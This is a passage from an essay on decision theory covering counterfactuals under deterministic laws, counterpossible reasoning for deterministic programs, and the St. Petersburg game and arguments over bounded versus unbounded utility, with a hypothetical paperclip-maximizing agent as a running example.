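Suppose a designer knew the true laws of physics and assigned probability zero to every world with other laws. The program might still have to consider impossible situations, because some of its options may be impossible.

Laws of nature are *deterministic* if any two worlds that obey them and are exactly alike at one time are alike at all times. Suppose our laws are deterministic and, together with yesterday's state of the universe, settle that the walker will take her umbrella this morning. Leaving it at home is then incompatible with the past and the laws. To choose sensibly, she still has to ask how wet she would get if she left it at home. A decision procedure that excluded everything that can't happen would exclude that question.

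The obvious reply, which is broadly right, is that she doesn't know what the past and the laws have settled. Both options are epistemically possible for her, so she can compare them as she would under any other uncertainty. But this leaves open how she should make the comparison, and one leading decision theory gets the comparison wrong.

### A bet on the laws

*Causal decision theory* tells agents to judge an act by what it would bring about. In its best-known form, the expected utility of an act *A* is

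*U*(*A*) = Σ Cr(*A* □→ *O*) *u*(*O*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *O*, and *u*(*O*) is the utility of each. *A* □→ *O* stands for the *counterfactual* "if the agent did *A*, *O* would result", and Cr is the agent's confidence that it is true. In Newcomb's problem, the theory recommends taking both boxes.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet to show that causal decision theory gives bad advice about laws of nature. In the version presented in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021), a scientist is finishing a paper on whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. She must either endorse or deny L, and she cares only about being right, which is worth 1, while being wrong is worth 0. If she is 99 percent confident in L, she should obviously endorse it.

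Causal decision theory disagrees if we combine it with David Lewis's version of the usual account of counterfactuals. On the usual account, we evaluate a counterfactual by considering the possible worlds most like ours where its supposition is true. Suppose I held on to a cup, and we ask what would have happened if I had dropped it. For Lewis, the most similar worlds where I drop it match ours until just before the drop, when a small violation of our laws, which he called a miracle, makes me let go. If our laws are deterministic, a world with exactly our past needs the miracle, because without it I would hold on to the cup there too.

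Now suppose L is true and the scientist endorses it. If she had denied it, there would have been a miracle, so L would have been false and her denial correct. Suppose instead that L is true and she denies it. If she had endorsed it, L would again have been false, so she would still have been wrong. If we assume that a small miracle can't turn a world where L is false into one where it is true, the possibilities are these:

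| What is actually the case | If she endorsed L, she would be | If she denied L, she would be |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | Right | Right |
| L is true and she denies it | Wrong | Wrong |
| L is false | Wrong | Right |

Denying L never does worse than endorsing it, and does better if L is false. Its expected utility is therefore higher by 0.01, the probability that L is false. More evidence for L would shrink this advantage but never reverse it. In his own proof, which doesn't need the assumption about miracles, Ahmed concludes that the theory at least permits her to deny L.

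This is absurd, because nobody thinks that denying a law of nature can make it false. Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr defend an alternative account of counterfactuals, which keeps the laws the same and lets the past vary instead. If I had dropped the cup, the universe would have been slightly different throughout its past, perhaps in the arrangement of a few atoms. Dorr thinks this is harmless, since people rarely care about such details. But Williamson and Sandgren construct another bet in which they matter. A scientist who is certain of determinism has excellent evidence for H, a claim about the exact state of the universe at some past time, and must endorse or deny it. On this account, if she had denied H, the past would have been different and H might have been false, so the theory again permits her to bet against her evidence.

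### Two ways to hold the laws fixed

The philosopher Daniel Nolan describes the problem as a choice between three unattractive options. Either the past would have been different if I had done otherwise, or the laws would have been different, or I couldn't have done otherwise. He proposes to avoid all three by admitting impossible worlds in the strict philosophical sense. Suppose the past and the laws jointly imply that I hold on to a cup. On his view, in the world most like ours where I drop it, the past and the laws are still exactly as they are here.

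Williamson and Sandgren use this as their first repair. If L is true here, it is still true in the nearest world where the scientist denies it, so her denial is wrong. Endorsing L now has an expected utility of 0.99, and denying it has an expected utility of 0.01.

The repair must limit how much can go wrong in an impossible world. Otherwise the nearest world where she doesn't endorse L might be one where she both does and doesn't endorse it, and so wins anyway. Williamson and Sandgren therefore count a world as less like ours the more impossibilities it contains. Nolan compares two impossible worlds, and the one where Thomas Hobbes secretly squares the circle is much more like ours than the one where every statement is true.

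The second repair uses only possible worlds. Williamson and Sandgren suggest reading the bet as a bet on whether *the actual world* obeys L, with "the actual world" as a *rigid designator*, a term that refers to the same thing whichever world we are describing. "Metre", for example, refers to the same length even when we imagine light moving faster. If the scientist had denied L, a miracle would have broken L in the world where she did so. But the bet is about our world, where L holds, so she would have lost.

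Someone could insist that the bet concerns the laws of whichever world results from her choice. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this isn't a proper decision problem, because what each act would lead to must not depend on which act she chooses. They also doubt that anyone cares about such a bet. They seem right about scientists, who want to know which laws hold here. It also means the original bet doesn't force anyone to accept impossible worlds.

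### Options the agent knows to be excluded

Holding the laws fixed creates a new problem when agents know something about what the laws exclude. In another of Ahmed's cases, an agent chooses between two bets on P, the proposition that the past and the laws determine that the agent takes the right-hand bet. If P is false, the past and the laws determine that the agent takes the left-hand bet.

| | P is true | P is false |
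|---|---|---|
| Left-hand bet | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Right-hand bet | Win $2 | Lose $10 |

The left-hand bet is better in both columns, so causal decision theory recommends it. But everyone who takes it loses a dollar, because P is then false, while everyone who takes the right-hand bet wins two. Neither repair helps here, since both treat P as something the agent's choice can't change.

To deal with this case, Williamson and Sandgren add a rule from another of their papers: an agent should disregard any outcome it knows would violate the actual laws, and compare the rest. The rule excludes both winning $10 and losing $10, so the agent takes the right-hand bet.

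The rule also explains why the scientist's knowledge matters. Suppose a physicist friend tells her that if L is true, it determines that she won't endorse it. She is still 99 percent confident in L, but she now knows that she can't endorse it and be right. Under the rule, endorsing L is worth 0 and denying it is worth 0.01, so she should deny it. Without this information, she can't rule out any combination of act and law, and she should endorse L.

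### Kment's alternative

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment objects that this approach needs a separate device for each kind of case, and that the devices fail even when combined. Suppose someone yesterday tossed a coin that lands tails 60 percent of the time. The left-hand bet now wins $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads, and the right-hand bet wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Anyone who takes the left-hand bet makes it certain that P is false, and so wins only if the coin landed heads, 40 percent of the time, while anyone who takes the right-hand bet wins 60 percent of the time. But no law prevents the agent from winning or losing either bet, so Williamson and Sandgren's rule removes nothing. Their theory still counts the chance that P is true in favour of the left-hand bet, and recommends it.

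Kment's own account doesn't use impossible worlds. Kment holds that an agent should hold fixed all the facts that its decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and judge each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If the left-hand bet is compatible with them, P is false, so the bet is worth 40 cents. If the right-hand bet is compatible with them, P is true, so that bet is worth 60 cents.

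This develops the walker's reply that she doesn't know which option is excluded. To judge leaving the umbrella at home, she considers only the combinations of past and laws that would allow it. If she takes the umbrella, none of those combinations was actual, but she couldn't have known that while deciding.

The account has some strange consequences. In one of Kment's examples, the scientist is 60 percent confident that L is true and determines that she denies it, 10 percent confident that L is true and determines that she endorses it, and 30 percent confident that L is false and both options are open. To judge endorsing, she discards the first possibility, which leaves a one in four chance that L is true. To judge denying, she discards the second, which leaves a one in three chance that L is false. On Kment's account, she should therefore deny L, although she is 70 percent confident in it.

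Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it has an awkward result. He also stipulates that if both options are open, she has one chance in seven of endorsing L. By her own probabilities, scientists in her position are then right 70 percent of the time when they endorse L and only 30 percent of the time when they deny it. Kment answers that these figures reflect what her act is evidence for, not what it affects, and that anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem already thinks such evidence is irrelevant.

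Kment's advice about that problem depends on what the player believes about determinism. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time and the player thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the player is certain that the past and the laws determine the choice, taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If the player thinks the past and the laws make one choice 99.99 percent likely, the values are $500,000 and $501,000, so the advice switches to taking both. Kment accepts this abrupt change because the probabilities that matter are conditional on each option's being compatible with the past and the laws, and those probabilities also change abruptly.

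### When another output is logically impossible

If the agent is a computer program, an option it doesn't choose may conflict with mathematics as well as with the past and the laws of nature. A deterministic program has only one output for a given input, and that output is a mathematical consequence of the program and the input. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, ask how such a program should work out what would happen if it returned something else. They call a counterfactual with a logically impossible premise a *counterpossible*.

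Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same program. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory treats the other copy's choice as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so the program defects. But two copies of one program can't return different outputs, so either both get 2 or both get 1. Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed, the program evaluates each choice as if its algorithm returned that choice everywhere it runs. It cooperates because 2 is better than 1.

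Soares and Fallenstein try two ways of making this precise. One is to draw a diagram of what depends on what, with a single point for the algorithm, and change the output there. But someone has to decide what else changes with it, because the opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or copy the agent only 80 percent of the time.

The other way is to search for proofs. The program goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each action, looks for a proof that taking it would lead to that outcome. In the game between copies, it finds no proof that either action yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

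This method can fail because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, which logicians call the *principle of explosion*. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and we use the method to find the best action for an agent that always picks Low. We can prove that this agent doesn't pick Medium, so we can also prove "if it picks Medium, it gets 3". If the search tries Medium before High, it wrongly returns Medium as the best. A reader's comment on *can you control the past* makes the same point about two identical programs that we know will defect. We can prove both that if one had cooperated, the other would have too, and that if one had cooperated, the other would still have defected.

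When the program evaluates its own algorithm, the method does get the best outcome it can prove to be available. But it requires knowing whether each proof exists, which no computer can always find out, and it doesn't handle chance. Soares and Fallenstein concede that a satisfactory general method may not exist. Still, people seem to reason sensibly about some logical impossibilities. Computer scientists can explain how internet encryption would fail if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve, and the explanation would still make sense if someone proved that some of these problems can't be solved quickly.

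#### Responses to situations that never occur

Updateless decision theory evaluates *policies*, which specify an action for every observation an agent could receive. A policy includes an action for seeing a green sky even if the sky is never green, just as a formula has a value for numbers nobody plugs into it.

Such entries can affect what actually happens. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, a perfect predictor leaves the box empty if the player would take both boxes on seeing the million. The box is then empty because of what the player would do in a situation that doesn't arise. The player never performs that act, but the predictor needs to know only what the player's decision procedure would return.

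### Whether impossible outcomes are irrelevant

A chess program doesn't need to consider illegal moves, and some people think agents should likewise ignore all impossible outcomes. Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, discusses this idea for problems like Newcomb's, where he finds that people dispute even basics that seem obvious. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies, the payoffs of 3 and 0 can be ignored because they require the copies to choose differently. This leaves a simple argument for cooperating, since mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection.

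But a deterministic agent can't discard every option that is in fact impossible, because only one would remain, leaving the agent nothing to compare. It can discard only the options it knows to be impossible before it decides. This version of the view is close to Williamson and Sandgren's rule about outcomes that break the laws, and it still requires the agent to evaluate options that the laws may turn out to exclude.

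James Joyce defends a different restriction. He argues that if the past and the laws allow only one option, the agent isn't really facing a choice, so it should deliberate as if they left its options open. Kment tests this with a choice between betting on determinism and betting against it. Betting on it wins a million dollars if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses a million dollars if determinism is true and wins one dollar if it is false. If Joyce's reasoning applies here, even an agent that is almost certain determinism is true should ignore that possibility and bet against it, risking a million dollars to win one dollar.

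### What this implies for worlds with other physics

Evaluating an option that the past and the laws exclude differs from evaluating the Doubling Box. Leaving an umbrella at home breaks no law of nature. The laws exclude it only in combination with the actual past, and if the past had been slightly different, the same laws would have led the walker to leave it there. A box that really doubled its paperclips every day forever would violate the speed-of-light limit whatever the past was like. A procedure can therefore evaluate all the walker's options without being any good at choosing in a world with different physics.

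The repairs to causal decision theory even give Vaniver some support. The theory went wrong because it let the laws of nature change when the scientist imagined acting differently, and Williamson and Sandgren correct this by holding the laws fixed. Kment goes further and regards it as "a form of wishful thinking" for an agent to consider worlds without a fact that it is certain of and that its decision doesn't affect. By that standard, if Clippy is certain that nothing travels faster than light, it should give no thought to a box that requires faster-than-light travel.

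Williamson and Sandgren think a decision theory should handle far-fetched cases. They defend their bet on the exact past state of the universe by saying that the bet is coherent and that the correct theory never recommends anything irrational. This is a version of the generality argument, and it needs its own defence, because it doesn't follow from the need to evaluate options that the laws of nature exclude.

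The logical cases don't require much larger changes. A program that imagines returning a different output is contradicting mathematics, which is stranger than imagining faster light, but it needs to change only that output and whatever depends on it. A policy may have an entry for the owner of a box that has just doubled for the thousandth time, but the entry makes no difference unless the situation can arise or someone responds to a prediction of that entry. The scientist does have to consider a world with other laws, but only because she isn't certain of L.

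## Gambles that nobody could offer

Three centuries before the Doubling Box, mathematicians were arguing about Nicolaus Bernoulli's St. Petersburg game, which promises a reward that nobody could pay. They wanted to know whether the game shows something wrong with maximising expected value, or whether it poses no problem because nobody could offer it.

### The game and the size of the bank

The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes *n* tosses. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected winnings, so their sum is infinite, as it was when Clippy tossed a coin to decide when to open the Doubling Box.

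Someone who maximised expected winnings would pay any price to play once, even though three games in four pay $4 or less. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought few of us would pay even $25.

With a finite bank, the game is worth very little. Suppose a casino has $33,554,432, which is 2^25, and hands over all of it if the first 25 tosses are tails. The first 25 prizes each add $1 to the expected winnings. A longer run has a one in 2^25 chance of happening and pays 2^25 dollars, which adds another $1, for a total of $26. The older of two articles on the game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives $25, which leaves out the payment for longer runs. Doubling the bank adds only $1. A casino with $1.1 trillion could offer a game worth $41, and one with a dollar for every atom in the observable universe could offer one worth about $267.

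These calculations assume that a player values every dollar equally. Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of money grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling of an amount adds the same utility. On that scale, the game is worth only $4 even with an unlimited bank. But Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes can make the expected utility infinite again. This happens if the prizes are $100, $10,000, $100,000,000 and so on, with the number of zeros doubling each time, because their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and so on. These prizes would exhaust a bank much sooner. A bank with 10^80 dollars could pay only the first six in full, and the game would be worth about $18 million to Bernoulli's player.

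### Whether the offer is a lie

Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory allows unbounded utility, wrote in 1983 that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, because "he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". A government could print the prize money, but Jeffrey thought the resulting inflation would make the largest prizes worth much less than they seem.

Calling the casino a liar is too strong, since people often make bets in good faith that they couldn't cover. The newer article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the casino doesn't need the money in advance, because it will owe a finite amount whatever happens and can raise it after the coin has landed. But this doesn't answer Jeffrey's main point. If the first heads comes on toss 300, the casino owes more dollars than there are atoms in the observable universe, and it couldn't raise that much even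 if it had made the offer in good faith and had unlimited time.

Instead of money, the casino could offer experiences as prizes, such as entering a monastery or climbing a mountain, as Robert Aumann suggested in 1977. The Encyclopedia describes a player connected to Robert Nozick's *Experience Machine*, a fictional device that can produce any experience, so that a run of *n* tosses earns an experience worth 2ⁿ utilons. This avoids inflation, but if Sandberg and Manheim are right, the universe within our reach can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, so even a perfect machine has a best experience to offer.

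Time is limited too, and Dagobert Brito argued in 1975 that this puts an upper limit on utility. Tyler Cowen and Jack High replied in 1988 that the prizes could include extra time as well as money, but unlimited extra time is no easier to supply than unlimited money. Tossing the coin also takes time, though in principle a single dart throw could replace the tosses. If the dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a line, it has a half chance of hitting the first half, a quarter chance of hitting the next quarter, and so on.

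So Jeffrey seems right that nobody could offer the game, in any currency. But a game that people could offer can still have a huge value for some agents. The agent that cares only about the number in a register values *n* bits of storage at 2ⁿ utilons. If a run of *n* tosses wins *n* bits, the reachable universe could store the prize for runs of up to about 8.3 × 10^121 tosses. The game is then worth about 8.3 × 10^121 utilons to this agent, which would give up 404 bits to play, although its chance of winning more than 20 bits is less than one in a million.

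Others reply that impossibility doesn't solve the puzzle. The older Encyclopedia article compares the game with Bertrand Russell's barber, who shaves all and only the men in his village who don't shave themselves. The puzzle about whether he shaves himself disappears once we see that there can be no such barber. But the description of the barber contradicts itself, whereas the game's description only requires more than our universe contains. This reply is a form of the generality argument, and Jeffrey could answer it as Vaniver might, by saying that a theory needs to work only for bets people can make. However, expected utility theory in particular can't ignore hypothetical gambles, because theorists use them to define utility.

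### Hypothetical gambles in the definition of utility

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a utility function from an agent's preferences between gambles. The preferences must meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
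- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same.

An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Its preferences determine the utility function except for the choice of a zero and a unit.

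For the walker, carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, halfway between getting wet and staying dry with free hands. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach, this means she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and tossing a coin to decide between the other two outcomes. Someone could run such a lottery, even though nobody does. Likewise, if 10^81 paperclips are worth ten times as much to Clippy as 10^80, Clippy is indifferent between 10^80 for certain and a one in ten chance of 10^81. But in a universe with room for only 10^80 paperclips, nobody could offer Clippy that gamble.

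This makes it awkward to dismiss impossible gambles altogether. Without them, we can say only that Clippy prefers the larger number of these two outcomes, and a bounded utility function could represent that preference equally well. There would then be no answer to whether Clippy's utility function is unbounded. Some philosophers avoid this by holding that one outcome can be ten times as good as another whether or not anyone could gamble on them. But those who define utility by preferences between gambles need at least some gambles that nobody could offer.

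Leonard Savage's 1954 theory requires many more such gambles. Savage derived an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences between *acts*, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to possible states of the world. His theory includes *constant acts*, which have the same outcome in every state. If sunbathing is one of the walker's outcomes, for example, she must have preferences about an act that leaves her sunbathing even in a downpour. A commenter on *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* (MichaelStJules 2022) objects that this set of acts is unreasonably broad, because it includes every mathematically possible pairing of states with outcomes.

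### Why Savage's axioms put a ceiling on utility

Savage's axioms also imply that utility is bounded, as Peter Fishburn proved in 1970. The proof relies on acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

Suppose an agent's utilities have no upper limit. We can then construct a St. Petersburg game, A, that pays 2, 4, 8 and so on in utilons. Let B be the same game, except that it pays 3 utilons instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads. Because Savage's acts include every assignment of outcomes to states, the agent must have preferences about both games.

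A is better than any single prize. For example, a shortened version of A that pays nothing after the first 1,001 tosses has an expected utility of 1,001, so it is better than a prize worth 1,000 utilons. A is at least as good as the shortened version because it never pays less. The same reasoning works for any other prize, and for B.

One of Savage's axioms implies that if an act is better than every outcome of another act, it is at least as good as that act. A is better than every prize in B, and B is better than every prize in A, so each is at least as good as the other and the agent must be indifferent between them. But by another axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, an agent should compare two acts only in the states where they differ. A and B differ only if the first toss lands heads, and B then pays more, so the agent must prefer B. This is a contradiction, so utilities must have an upper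 limit. With a limit of 1,000 utilons, the contradiction does not arise because the best prizes are worth more than either game.

As Goodsell (2023) explains in *Unbounded Utility*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory sets no limit on the utility of outcomes, but excludes any single gamble whose prizes have utilities with no upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy claims that the theory's conditions imply a ceiling too, but its argument uses continuity to show only that no outcome can have infinite utility. Every outcome for Clippy has finite utility, yet the utilities of its paperclips have no upper limit. If we add the St. Petersburg game to the gambles the theory covers, continuity does require a ceiling. Without one, any positive chance of playing is better than every fixed prize, so no gamble between the game and nothing is exactly as good as a prize worth 1, which violates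 continuity.

### Timidity and recklessness

Both proofs of a ceiling use gambles with infinitely many prizes. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that problems arise even with finitely many. In its example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives him ten years with probability 0.999. He accepts, and the devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the man has a less than 1 in 10^21 chance of getting 10^50,000 years, and he dies that night.

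Every trade looks worth making, but the whole series looks disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for evaluating such gambles must have one of three unwelcome features:

- A *timid* theory sometimes lets an agent refuse a slight reduction in the probability of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes.
- A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain prize for an arbitrarily small chance of some finite but much larger one.
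- A *non-transitive* theory sometimes ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

Under expected utility theory, agents with unbounded utility are reckless, and agents with bounded utility are timid. Suppose an agent values *n* paperclips at 10 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) utilons. Ten paperclips are worth just over 9.990, while a 99.9 percent chance of any larger number is worth less than 9.990. The agent would keep ten paperclips rather than accept a one in a thousand risk of getting none, even if it would otherwise get a googol.

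Timidity also makes the value of our choices depend on places we can't affect. If enough good things have happened in remote galaxies, the universe's value may be so close to the ceiling that helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost nothing. To illustrate a problem with recklessness, Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who could build an excellent society but spend nearly all their resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. The more they search, the surer they become that it is impossible, but under a reckless theory they should continue as long as any chance remains.

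Physical limits can make the devil's offer harmless, but only if they end the trades before the man's chance of survival becomes tiny. If nobody could live for more than 10^100 years, the devil would have to stop after 100 trades, when the man would still have a 90 percent chance of living that long. But suppose each trade multiplied the years by ten and halved the chance. Someone who values every year equally would accept every trade, and after 100 trades would have less than one chance in 10^30 of surviving the night.

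### Christiano's impossibility result

In 2022 Paul Christiano posted a short proof on LessWrong that uses even weaker assumptions than Savage's. He assumes only that an agent has preferences between lotteries and that these meet three conditions. He doesn't assume that the preferences are complete or transitive, or that the agent has a utility function.

The first condition, *antisymmetry*, is that the agent never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A. The second, *unbounded utilities*, is that there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before, in the sense that the agent would rather have a fair coin toss between the next outcome and some fixed baseline than get the current outcome for certain. The third, *dominance*, is that if we replace every prize in a lottery with something the agent prefers, the agent prefers the new lottery, even if there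 are infinitely many prizes.

Clippy can show why these conditions conflict. Take nothing as the baseline, and let the series of outcomes be 1, 3, 9, 27 paperclips and so on. The following lottery brings out the contradiction:

| Chance | Prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Nothing | 1 paperclip |
| 1/3 | 1 paperclip | A coin toss for 3 paperclips or nothing |
| 1/6 | 3 paperclips | A coin toss for 9 or nothing |
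| 1/12 | 9 paperclips | A coin toss for 27 or nothing |
| … | … | … |

Clippy prefers every replacement to the original prize, since a coin toss for three paperclips is worth 1.5 and a single paperclip is worth 1. By dominance, it prefers the new lottery. But the new lottery gives a 1/3 chance of one paperclip, a 1/6 chance of three, a 1/12 chance of nine and so on. The chance of nothing is half of the remaining 2/3, or 1/3. These are the same chances as before, so Clippy prefers the lottery to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

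Few people would give up antisymmetry. Christiano considers it easiest to give up unbounded utilities, but notes that this condition describes what an agent wants, so it isn't clear that a theorist is entitled to reject it. We could instead give up dominance, for example by refusing to compare lotteries whose expected utility is infinite. Christiano finds this unsatisfying because the agent would then have no reason to accept an extra dollar in every outcome of the lottery. One reader wondered why someone with infinite expected wealth should care about the dollar.

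If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, the same lottery can seem both worse and better than nothing. Suppose a lottery gives a half chance of winning 1, a quarter chance of losing 3, an eighth chance of winning 9, a sixteenth chance of losing 27, and so on. If the first result is paired with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair has a negative expectation, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. But if the first result, a gain, is set aside and the second is paired with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, each pair has a positive expectation, so the lottery seems better than nothing. To avoid this contradiction, an agent with such preferences must reject the principle that a lottery made up entirely of lotteries better than nothing is better than nothing.

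The set-up also assumes that the agent has preferences over every lottery, including those with infinitely many prizes. One commenter thought this was the weakest point in the argument, and Christiano agreed that someone with unbounded utilities should probably reject this assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory can be restricted to gambles with finitely many prizes. But a ban on all infinite gambles would exclude some harmless ones. The older Encyclopedia article gives the example of a life insurance policy that pays $100 for every birthday its holder has reached. There is no definite maximum age, so the policy has no largest payout, but its expected value is finite and an insurer can price it. A ban would have to target gambles with infinite or undefined expectations instead.

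### Whether impossible gambles reveal a defect

Nobody will ever run Christiano's lottery, but in the discussion below his post, he argued that it is still evidence against unbounded preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and then learns that B can't happen, the cycle no longer causes trouble. Christiano would still distrust the intuition behind it, because an intuition that correctly reflected what the person wants wouldn't have led to a cycle.

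The commenter who had questioned the set-up was less sure. They would expect a Las Vegas casino that offered the St. Petersburg game to run out of money, and would be suspicious of any world where it seemed able to pay forever. They thought the speed of light might be a clue that no agent in any real universe could face such a choice. They were happy to use probabilities and utilities to decide whether to go out for milk, but doubted that it makes sense to treat whole universes as outcomes and assign probabilities to them. Still, they granted that a way of reasoning looks bad if it breaks down in a lawful scenario, even one that never occurs. Anyone who keeps unbounded utilities would need to explain what is wrong with the scenario.

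Another reader pointed out, much as Sandberg and Manheim do, that physics seems to allow only finitely many outcomes, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. But Christiano objects to preferences like Clippy's, which also cover physically impossible outcomes.

His comparison with a cycle seems to be the weak point. A cycle is a conflict among three preferences, but Clippy can rank all gambles with finitely many prizes by their expected number of paperclips without conflict. The contradiction arises only when we extend dominance to lotteries with infinitely many prizes, so the fault may lie in the extension rather than in Clippy's preferences. Christiano also doubts that such lotteries are so remote, since someone who is unsure how large the universe is may already face something like one.

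The philosopher Vann McGee devised a series of bets that makes the case against unbounded utility more vivid. In a simple version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. On the first bet, Clippy loses 1 paperclip if heads comes on toss 1 and wins 3 if it comes on toss 2. On the second, it loses 4 on toss 2 and wins 9 on toss 3. On the third, it loses 10 on toss 3 and wins 21 on toss 4, and so on. Each bet has a positive expected value. The first, for example, is worth −½ + ¾ = ¼. But if Clippy accepts them all, it loses one paperclip no matter which toss lands heads. If heads comes on toss 2, for example, it wins 3 on the first bet and loses 4 on the second.

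The trap requires infinitely many bets and unlimited stakes. If the bookmaker can offer only ten bets, Clippy still loses one paperclip about 99.9 percent of the time, but it has one chance in 2,048 of winning 3,069, which more than makes up for the likely loss. McGee knew that nobody could carry out the full series. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a defence of bounded utility, quotes him as saying it would be surprising if the finite number of our choices "were a prerequisite for rationality". His view gives a reason to want a theory that covers infinite series of choices, but it doesn't show that the theory must put a ceiling on utility. Clippy could also avoid the loss by judging the bets as a whole and declining a package that is certain to cost it a paperclip.

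### Living with unbounded utility, or without it

Goodsell accepts unbounded utility and asks which principles are compatible with it. He points out that many plausible ethical theories imply it, including those on which each additional good life adds the same amount of value. He keeps the orthodox principles as far as possible, accepts some surprising results, and proves that the remaining axioms are consistent. He has to give up the form of the sure-thing principle that covers infinitely many cases at once, but he keeps more modest principles. His later article, *Decision theory unbound* (2024), likewise uses the paradoxes to find out which basic principles about probability and value are correct. *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's theory in a similar way. Its axioms allow unbounded utility, but admit the St. Petersburg game only as one of the theory's "second-class citizens".

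Defenders of unbounded utility can still compare some infinite gambles. Mark Colyvan's *Petrograd game* pays one more unit of utility than the St. Petersburg game however the coin lands. Both games have infinite expected utility, so the usual formula can't rank them. Colyvan proposed taking the difference between the two payoffs for each outcome and averaging those differences. The average is 1, so the Petrograd game ranks higher, as it should.

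Other results are harder to accept. Suppose Clippy has a ticket to one St. Petersburg game and could swap it for a ticket to another, played with a separate coin. Before either game is played, the tickets are equally good. But whatever prize its own ticket pays, Clippy will then prefer the other ticket, because an unplayed game is better than any finite prize. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a serious objection to recklessness, and timid theories avoid it.

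*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies more on introspection than on such proofs. When its author imagines improving a utopia, each change seems to matter less than the last, as if the utopia were approaching an optimum. Clippy wouldn't experience this, since it could always add another paperclip. Introspection is a reasonable way for people to learn about their own values, but it can't show that every rational agent's utility has an upper bound.

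One commenter on the post compared McGee's bets with the infinite sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …. Each pair of terms adds 1 if we pair them from the beginning, but subtracts 1 if we set the first term aside and pair the rest. Mathematicians conclude that some sums have no value, not that there must be a largest whole number. In the same way, an agent with unbounded utility might conclude that some gambles have no expected utility. Unlike a mathematician, though, an agent may have to accept or reject such a gamble, and then it needs another way to decide.

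The same commenter asked where the ceiling should be. If it is low enough to affect ordinary decisions, it resembles the insensitivity to large numbers that people show when they would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds or 200,000. If it is extremely high, a bounded agent will behave almost exactly like an unbounded one. Anyone who set the ceiling at the greatest utility that physics allows would have to change their values whenever cosmologists revised their estimate of how much of the universe we can reach.

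## Expected utility for an agent unsure of its physics

Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Suppose Clippy is 99.9 percent sure that physics likewise limits how many paperclips anyone can make. It still has to decide how to account for the 0.1 percent chance that there is no such limit.

Suppose Clippy must choose between two machines. The ordinary machine makes one paperclip if physics has limits, and otherwise breaks down. The exotic machine makes *V* paperclips if physics has no limits, and otherwise breaks down. Clippy's *credence*, or degree of belief, that physics has no limits is 0.001. The ordinary machine's expected utility is therefore 0.999 and the exotic machine's is 0.001 × *V*, so the exotic machine is better when *V* exceeds 999. In general, if Clippy's credence is *p*, the exotic machine is better when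 *V* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *p* is one in a billion, this threshold is just under a billion. The threshold is finite whenever *p* is above zero, so if an agent's utility function is unbounded, the utility of some conceivable outcome exceeds it.

If physics does have limits, Clippy chooses the exotic machine and gets nothing. The limit on realisable utility doesn't protect Clippy, because its choice depends only on what it thinks is possible. An agent with a utility ceiling of 10, for whom one paperclip is worth 5, would choose the ordinary machine however large *V* was, because the exotic machine's expected utility could never exceed 0.01.

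### Pascal's mugging

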